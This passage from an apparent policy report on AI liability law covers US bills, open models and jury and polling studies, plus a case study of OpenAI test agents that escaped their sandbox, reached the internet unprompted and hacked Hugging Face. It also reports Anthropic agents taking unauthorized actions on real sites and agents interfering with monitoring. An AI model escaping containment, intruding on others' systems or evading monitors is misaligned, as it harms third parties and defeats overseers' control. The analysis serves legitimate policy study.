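Bessent has a point about incentives, but his principle that creators should be liable for whatever they build is strict liability, which American courts seldom apply to software. Congress would have to pass a law like the CLAIM Act to put his principle into practice.

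Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share that responsibility. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that in civil cases the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he warned that having to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

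Ohm is probably right that courts could adapt, but it would take them years, and settlements like Garcia's would leave them few chances to set a clear rule.

The administration has also acted outside the courts. On 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later his new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't say what would happen if they refused. According to 葉, Ohm had just told senators that existing law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their frontier models. California's law does, however, require reports of some serious incidents. Politico also describes abrupt White House restrictions on the release of new models. Developers thus face a lot of government pressure, but much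 of it comes without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a regulation would normally provide.

### Cost, open models and conflicting state laws

Opponents of new laws mostly argue that such laws would slow American companies down. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy.

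Evidence from other industries suggests that moderate liability can encourage research, so liability won't necessarily discourage it. But the AI LEAD Act is unusually broad. The main duties under the state laws fall only on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, while the AI LEAD Act's summary mentions no exemption for small companies. The act also defines an AI system as almost any software that uses machine learning or statistics to make recommendations. Two people selling an app that suggests recipes could face the same rules as OpenAI, although their app would be much less likely to hurt anyone.

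Open models are harder to fit into these schemes. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban them, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite is more likely. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to give advice on terrorism and biological weapons.

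The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes would make a developer liable for foreseeable disasters involving an open model for five years after its release. An American company would have to take that liability seriously and might stop releasing open models. Moonshot, which is based in China, might continue because a state court would struggle to collect money from it. More people would then probably use foreign models whose developers are not held accountable in the United States.

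The AI LEAD Act deals better with foreign developers. They would have to name an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits. If a court still couldn't reach the developer, an American business that deployed the model would be liable in its place. That would give businesses a reason to avoid models from developers that nobody could sue, though a criminal could still download one.

Companies also complain about following different rules in every state. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. The problem is smaller for frontier models, because Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate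 that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid them.

Several proposals in Congress would override state laws. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a federal duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

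A single federal law would be simpler, and the Senate version might be stricter than anything the states have passed. The danger is that it could override too much state law. An override limited to laws such as SB 53 would mainly affect reports and audits. But the negligence and defective design claims against OpenAI and Character.AI also rest on state law, so a carelessly worded override could abolish the liability that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on.

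## Case study: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

California's suit against OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, is also based on state law. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Within four months, the incident had involved voluntary promises, a reporting law, the threat of lawsuits and public investigators, so it offers a rare chance to compare them on the same facts.

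### From the first warning signs to the lawsuit

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had confined them to an isolated environment and switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse, because refusals would have hidden how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the models were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and began looking for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which seemed a likely place to find the answers. Nobody had told them to do this, and it didn't improve their scores.

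Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts dealing with a security problem the agents have caused, then resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
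| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside researchers publish theirs |
| By early September | California's attorney general opens an investigation, in which he issues subpoenas |
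| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI's first announcement left out some unflattering details. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity and that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped it on their side. The August report shows that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public. It also discloses the warning signs from late May. The leaders who handled the security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were, so the tests resumed, and the intrusion followed within days.

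Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether managers should have stopped them earlier.

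### Who bore the loss?

Hugging Face was a third party that could not have bought or used the main model involved, because OpenAI had not released it. Hugging Face had to find the intruding agents, shut them out and work out what they had accessed. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the account owners.

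OpenAI's August post gives no figure for Hugging Face's costs and doesn't mention paying them. OpenAI did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies OpenAI's models to security teams. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

The incident disrupted OpenAI too. The company paused some training and moved staff to security work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But these disruptions came from repairing its own safeguards and did not compensate anyone else.

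If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have a better case than PocketOS or most of the families suing over chatbots. Causation would be fairly easy to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the intrusion. To prove carelessness, Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI already had systems that monitored much of its other internal work, but did not run them on these tests. To measure its models' hacking ability, OpenAI needed to switch off their refusals, but it had no such reason to leave the tests unmonitored.

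OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that system with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. Even so, extending an existing precaution to one more set of tests looks like a small burden under the Hand formula.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Its first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, told KQED in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that one focus of the job had been what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. OpenAI's best defence might be that Hugging Face shared the fault, since the agents used login details that some users had left exposed. But the agents also used flaws in Hugging Face's software that nobody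 had known about, and a court would be less likely to blame Hugging Face for those.

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and controlled the test environment, so, unusually, no deployer or customer shared the blame. The case is therefore a good guide to accidents inside a developer, but not to accidents like PocketOS's, in which any of several companies could have prevented the loss.

### Had OpenAI broken a standard?

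California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

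The exclusion makes sense for misbehaviour that stays inside a test, because developers provoke it to see what a model will do, but much less sense once the agents attack another company. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an AI agent may have to tell the public about an attack when the agent's developer does not have to.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a yearly outside audit of each leading developer's safety practices and a way to shut models down. Wiener is not neutral about his own bill, and his claim can't be tested, but an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without its usual monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the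 AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter law after the incident.

The international texts had little effect either, since the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover testing before release and the Hiroshima code has no serious penalty. OpenAI's test environment wasn't as secure as the code recommends, though OpenAI could reply that it had tested the environment beforehand and the agents exploited unknown flaws.

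Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites a Politico report that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A state can enforce a signed agreement far more easily than a pledge on a company's website, but the main press reports of Bonta's suit do not mention a claim that OpenAI breached this one.

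### California v. OpenAI

Other states had acted first, sending OpenAI a letter in early August (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

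In its announcement, Pennsylvania says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was a research prototype never intended for the public. This matters because consumer protection law mostly concerns what companies sell or tell people. Nobody had bought this model, so a state relying on that law has to find a misleading statement by OpenAI.

California did not sign the letter, but its suit takes this approach, among others. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, and Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describe three main claims:

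- OpenAI is a public nuisance, because testing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk.
- It has competed unfairly by breaking the law and ignoring its own policies. Unlike the nonprofits suing the developers in San Francisco, the attorney general doesn't have to show that he has lost money or property.
- It has misled the public by promising strong safeguards that it removed while training and testing its models.

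A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of the general public, such as a polluted river. California courts have applied the idea to products before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already on people's walls, whereas OpenAI's agents had harmed a few organisations, and Bonta is asking the court to treat the risk of worse harm as a public nuisance.

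The claim about promises is probably easier to prove, though that depends on OpenAI's exact words. OpenAI could argue that its assurances covered only the products people use, which kept their safeguards. If the claim succeeds, it will show that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences.

According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the intrusion one of "80 known incidents". A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as this intrusion. Still, the number suggests that the company regularly lost control of agents in its tests.

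California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, repay people who lost money, and pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people misled by a safety promise.

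According to Smalley, OpenAI replies that the suit seems to target it for a problem that all the major developers have found. It adds that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is broadly true. Anthropic and Meta disclosed agents breaking into outside systems soon afterwards, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on the same level of its risk scale.

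But the reply is a weak legal defence. *The T.J. Hooper* is a precedent against excusing a company because its whole industry is careless, and a misleading promise is still misleading if competitors have the same problem. The reply works better as an argument about policy. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had interfered with monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later. Bonta would have had less to cite against a developer that had published nothing, which gives developers a reason not to disclose, as Ramakrishnan warns.

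### What each mechanism contributed

OpenAI's voluntary measures produced the fastest results. It named itself as the source of the attack the day after it made the connection, though no reporting law required it to. By late August it required monitoring for all tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. Staff should now stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. These rules address the failures that led to the intrusion, and a court could hardly have imposed them so quickly.

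However, OpenAI was already under pressure. Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and others might have traced it. Fortune (2026) reports that AI executives were soon demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI can also relax its new rules whenever it likes.

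The reporting duty had no effect because the law did not apply. The effect of the threat of liability is less clear. OpenAI published admissions that would help anyone who sued it, including that the incident "should never have occurred", so fear of lawsuits did not stop it from disclosing them. But if California's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI was much less open with officials who could use its answers against it. The limits on the outside review fit the same pattern, because they kept the researchers from examining the questions a court would ask about negligence.

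Public enforcement was slow, but it revealed that there had been more than 80 losses of control, a figure OpenAI had not given in any of its announcements about the intrusion. Members of Congress had also demanded records, with little success. A court might obtain more, because it can penalise a company that withholds evidence.

One incident is enough to prove that a gap in the law exists, but not to show how often agents break into other companies' systems. This case became public because the victim noticed the intrusion and disclosed it, which might not happen in other cases. One incident also can't show which mechanism would have prevented the attack. OpenAI changed its practices before California sued, so the suit didn't cause those changes, but the expectation of a suit might have. Bad publicity or alarm among OpenAI's staff might also have caused them, and it would take many more cases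 to distinguish these causes.

### Anthropic's late discoveries and the White House's warning

OpenAI's disclosure had one clear benefit outside the company. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins. In September it disclosed a fourth, dating from January, which is described in SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Some of the affected organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training and security tests.

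On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that required payment or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the cases much less serious than its earlier ones.

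The known details mostly support this. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a test model sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into its systems. Police in Philadelphia also received a false tip about a murder, which could have done more harm if detectives had spent time on it or suspected an innocent person.

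Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, so by its account most of the delay was in noticing them. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but without the names the public cannot check how serious the incidents were.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded the same day by demanding immediate reports and repairs, which it called "not optional". It also expected Anthropic to help the affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed. This response goes further than SB 53 because it covers minor incidents and asks developers to remedy harm whether or not they were careless.

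But the statement cited no law imposing the duty, and referred instead to the memorandum that developers had signed with the administration. The White House's demand would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which California's reporting law did not, but unlike that law, the demand carries no stated fine.

The task force may still produce firmer measures. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should deal with the technology. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

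A duty to report immediately would not have revealed the May visa application any sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about it until September. It would not necessarily have helped with OpenAI's warning signs in May either, because they never reached the right managers in a form they understood. To catch such cases, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests, review the records within a fixed time, and give a named person the authority to stop a test.

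## Jury experiments and opinion surveys

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in an American court, a jury would probably decide how much each side was at fault. The main chatbot suits have either settled or not yet reached a jury, so the best evidence of how jurors would divide fault comes from experiments with invented cases.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

For Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors. All had a university degree and had passed a short test on what counts as fault in law. Each judged two of four accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

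- A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows a diet plan that a friend got from a chatbot, ignoring its warning to see a doctor. He also fasts on the friend's advice, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trains its model on the text, and the model later gives long excerpts to strangers.
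- A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes the data of a shop that shares the server.

The jurors divided the fault three times. At first they could assign it to the victim, the user, the AI company or the AI system. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they divided it among the other three. Finally they learned how the law turns fault into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

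In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of the answers about the novel and the deleted data, but much less often in the other two cases, where the company's product had not clearly contributed to the harm. One juror gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because it was not directly involved.

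When the AI was no longer an option, jurors did not simply give its share to the company. Three jurors had given the same first answer about the novel (10% for the author, 35% for the editor, 40% for the company and 15% for the AI), but their second answers differed a lot.

| | Author (victim) | Editor (user) | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Second juror | 12% | 41% | 47% |
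| Third juror | 25% | 45% | 30% |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share, although there was more fault to assign.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) left the victim, the user or both with noticeably more fault than before. But that figure includes people like the second juror, who divided the AI's share among the others in proportion to their fault, as American courts usually do when a party can't pay. Only 27% of the answers gave the victim or the user more than a proportional increase, and this is the better measure of whether jurors were letting the company off. Even that figure may be a little high, because every juror could blame the AI at first and some of the changes may be second thoughts. Real verdict forms don't list the AI, and people who had never had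 the option might divide the fault differently.

The average shares mostly reflect how the researchers wrote the cases, so a jury that heard different facts could easily reach a different figure. After the AI was removed, the victim got 64% of the fault for the diet and 41% for the deleted data. The deleted-data case resembles PocketOS's, but the shop owner had promised to manage the server and ignored two emails recommending free backups.

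The study also can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, such as Anthropic and Cursor, because one company played both roles in every case. Such companies would probably share the risk by contract, as Nguyen and colleagues expect, but the contract doesn't limit whom the victim can sue.

### From percentages to dollars

How much the author recovers depends on two kinds of rule. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the victim's award by the victim's own share of the fault. The third juror assigned the author 25% of the fault, so he could recover $75,000 of his $100,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the full $75,000 from the AI company, even though it bore only 30% of the fault. Under proportional liability, the company would owe $30,000, and if the editor had no money, the author would get nothing more. Under the first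 juror's split, the author could collect $90,000 from the company with joint and several liability, or $55,000 with proportional liability.

Some states set sharp cut-offs for fault. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Under milder rules, a victim gets nothing if they are 50% or more at fault, or a company must cover the other defendant's share only if its own is at least 51%. One percentage point can then decide most of the award, which might tempt jurors to adjust their findings to help the victim.

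Few jurors moved their answers across the cut-off in the final round. It happened in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) from jurors who learned a rule with a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from those who learned only the gradual rules. One juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the same explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had given an assurance about data safety that the case never mentioned. None of the jurors who explained their changes mentioned the money.

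This is only moderately reassuring, because when Nguyen and colleagues combined all the rules, they found a small but statistically significant shift in the victim's favour. For the 51% rule, their results are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 15 percentage points in answers that favoured the victim. They also cite Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to give victims more than half the fault in states where victims would then receive nothing. That study compared states, so other differences between them may explain the result. But real jurors also meet the victim and discuss the case with each other.

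Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect victims when the user can't pay, but it wouldn't help when jurors reassign the AI's share of fault to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers. The experiment gives some reason to think that jurors would seldom invent fault to make a rich company pay. It didn't test whether the rule would make companies more careful, or whether they would stop serving risky customers, as DuPont did with implant makers.

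### Blaming the developer or the user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested the hypothetical case that van der Merwe and colleagues discuss, in which a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

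| What the user and the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful method, and it made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. This fits the moral argument that a user who sets only an innocent goal, as Heyneman did with Davos, bears less blame than one who orders the harm. However, when the researchers swapped the roles, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI for the same action.

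In another experiment, the researchers added the developer to the story. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the harm, although it was further from the hacking than the user. With the developer included, they rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall. A user sued over an agent's actions would therefore have good reason to bring the developer into the case.

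Participants also judged an agentic tool to be more of a cause than the language model inside it. Jurors might blame Cursor more than Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence, because participants rated the software and not the companies behind it.

Older experiments on automated cars gave conflicting results. In a 2020 study, people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes, but a 2021 study found that people blamed automated drivers more. In a 2023 experiment by Gabriel Lima and others on who should pay when machines cause harm, people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

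### What the public wants

Pollsters seldom ask directly about liability, and when they do, an advocacy group has often paid for the question. The poll in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) covered 2,000 American adults between 6 and 11 September 2025 and asked which of two statements came closer to their view:

- People harmed by faulty AI recommendations "should be able to hold AI developers and/or deployers liable for damages". 59% chose this.
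- "Congress should protect AI companies from liability" for unintended harm, for instance if an AI helps someone make a biological weapon. 20% chose this.

The other 21% were unsure. The wording favours the first answer, because only people who choose the second have to accept something as alarming as a biological weapon. The phrase "and/or" also makes it impossible to tell whether respondents meant developers or deployers. An older poll, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, found that 73% of voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from technology they create. That institute is also an advocacy group. Neither result shows whether people would go as far as supporting strict liability.

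The evidence on regulation is better. The table below draws on Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

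| Poll of American adults | Date in 2026 | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 people) | 16 June–19 July | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Verasight (1,690) | 18–19 June | Who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
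| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| AP-NORC (2,140) | 24–28 September | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important: about 80% |

The Quinnipiac question comes closest to whether developers should have to follow safety standards, and it includes a downside, which makes the 86% more convincing. But it leaves out who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that broke them. Support for regulation is also bipartisan. In the Annenberg poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

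Few Americans seem willing to rely on the companies' own promises. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Gallup found in 2026 that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Many people also distrust rules that the industry proposes for itself. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought such proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% to protect the public.

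University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. Pew conducted the survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, according to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). People can want the government to have the final say and still doubt that it will use its power well. This doubt might be an argument for relying on courts as well, but these polls didn't measure whether people would trust a jury more.

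Campaigners sometimes claim more public support than they have. Public Citizen, one of the groups suing to block the most advanced models, says in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters overwhelmingly oppose developing and deploying AI. But only 30% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Many people also know little about the details. When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a particular model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The polls suggest that voters would accept much stricter rules for developers, but they don't show whether those rules would prevent accidents or be fair to the companies or people who have to pay.

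### What a panel of experts thought

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek "can be held accountable for how their products are developed". The Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* reports that 73% agreed or strongly agreed.

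This result supports developer liability less than it seems to. The statement uses the word "can", not "should", and it concerns how a company develops its product, not who pays if the product hurts someone. A panellist could agree with it and still want deployers to pay for most accidents. One panellist, Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki, couldn't imagine any fundamental disagreement with the statement, which suggests that it didn't cover the hardest questions.

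Among the panellists, Philip Dawson of the insurance startup Armilla argued that binding rules mostly target deployers, so a deployer may have to answer for a fault that began in the developer's model. Stefaan Verhulst of GovLab wanted to divide accountability according to control and influence. Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer of GitHub, would put responsibility on those who sell commercial products but protect developers of open-source components, because she feared that holding those developers responsible would harm innovation.

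Amit Shah, who runs the software company Instalily, objected that carmakers don't answer for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank also compared AI to cars, but concluded that carmakers have to meet safety standards, sellers have to make sure cars are fit for sale, and drivers need training. Gupta's version fits AI agents better, because an agent may choose the harmful act itself. But Ben Dias, the chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, pointed out that it is still hard to tell whether a failure came from how the developer built the model or how someone else used it.
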